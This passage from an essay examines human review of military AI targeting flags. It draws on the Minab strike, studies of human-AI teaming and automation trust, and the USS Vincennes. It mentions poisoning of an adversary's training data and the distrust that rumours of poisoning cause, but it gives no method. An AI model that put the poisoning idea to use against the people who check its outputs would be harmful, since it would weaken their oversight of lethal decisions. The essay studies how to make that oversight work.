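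The experiments support the critics on one point, since people shown a label miss errors they might otherwise catch, but they don't show that review is useless. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better than either when the people alone were better than the AI. Reviewers may well be better than a corrupted model at judging the class it gets wrong, but it is hard for them to know which class that is.

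People approved the Minab strike, so human approval alone didn't prevent it. But the team that should have specialised in preventing such mistakes had only one person left and never saw the site. This makes Minab weaker evidence against human control than it first appears, because it offers little evidence about how a well-staffed review with access to the analyst's notes would have done.

A military force could test how accurately its own reviewers judge a classifier's flags. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictitious weapons into the stream of luggage images and record how many the screeners notice. In training, a targeting cell could similarly give reviewers a mix of flags known to be true and flags known to be false, at the pace it expects in war. It could then use the rejection rate for each kind in calculations like those above.

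### The cost of distrusting a sound model

Reviewers can also reject too many correct flags. The model in the launcher example misses 5 launchers in 100. If talk of poisoning leads reviewers to reject three in ten of its correct flags, they will miss another 28 or 29, any of which may then fire at a town or a base. Conti counted this kind of hesitation among the benefits of poisoning an adversary's data, though a rumour of poisoning might produce some of it without any corrupted data.

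In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless someone had explained why it might err. The explanation made them rely on the aid more, whether or not that was warranted, so analysts who are told about a model's weaknesses should still be given its measured error rates.

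People can fail to use correct data in a crisis for other reasons. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. Stress and a mistaken expectation probably explain the crew's mistake better than distrust of the system, but a crew that relied on the recorded altitude would have had a strong reason to hold fire.

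Albergotti expects the public to judge deaths from automation more harshly than deaths from human error, even if automated systems are safer overall. Albergotti notes that a single accident ended Uber's self-driving programme. A similar reaction to Minab could lead a force to abandon software that prevents more mistakes than it causes. Abandoning the software would not have corrected the record on the school, which people had left unchanged for years before Maven recommended the site.
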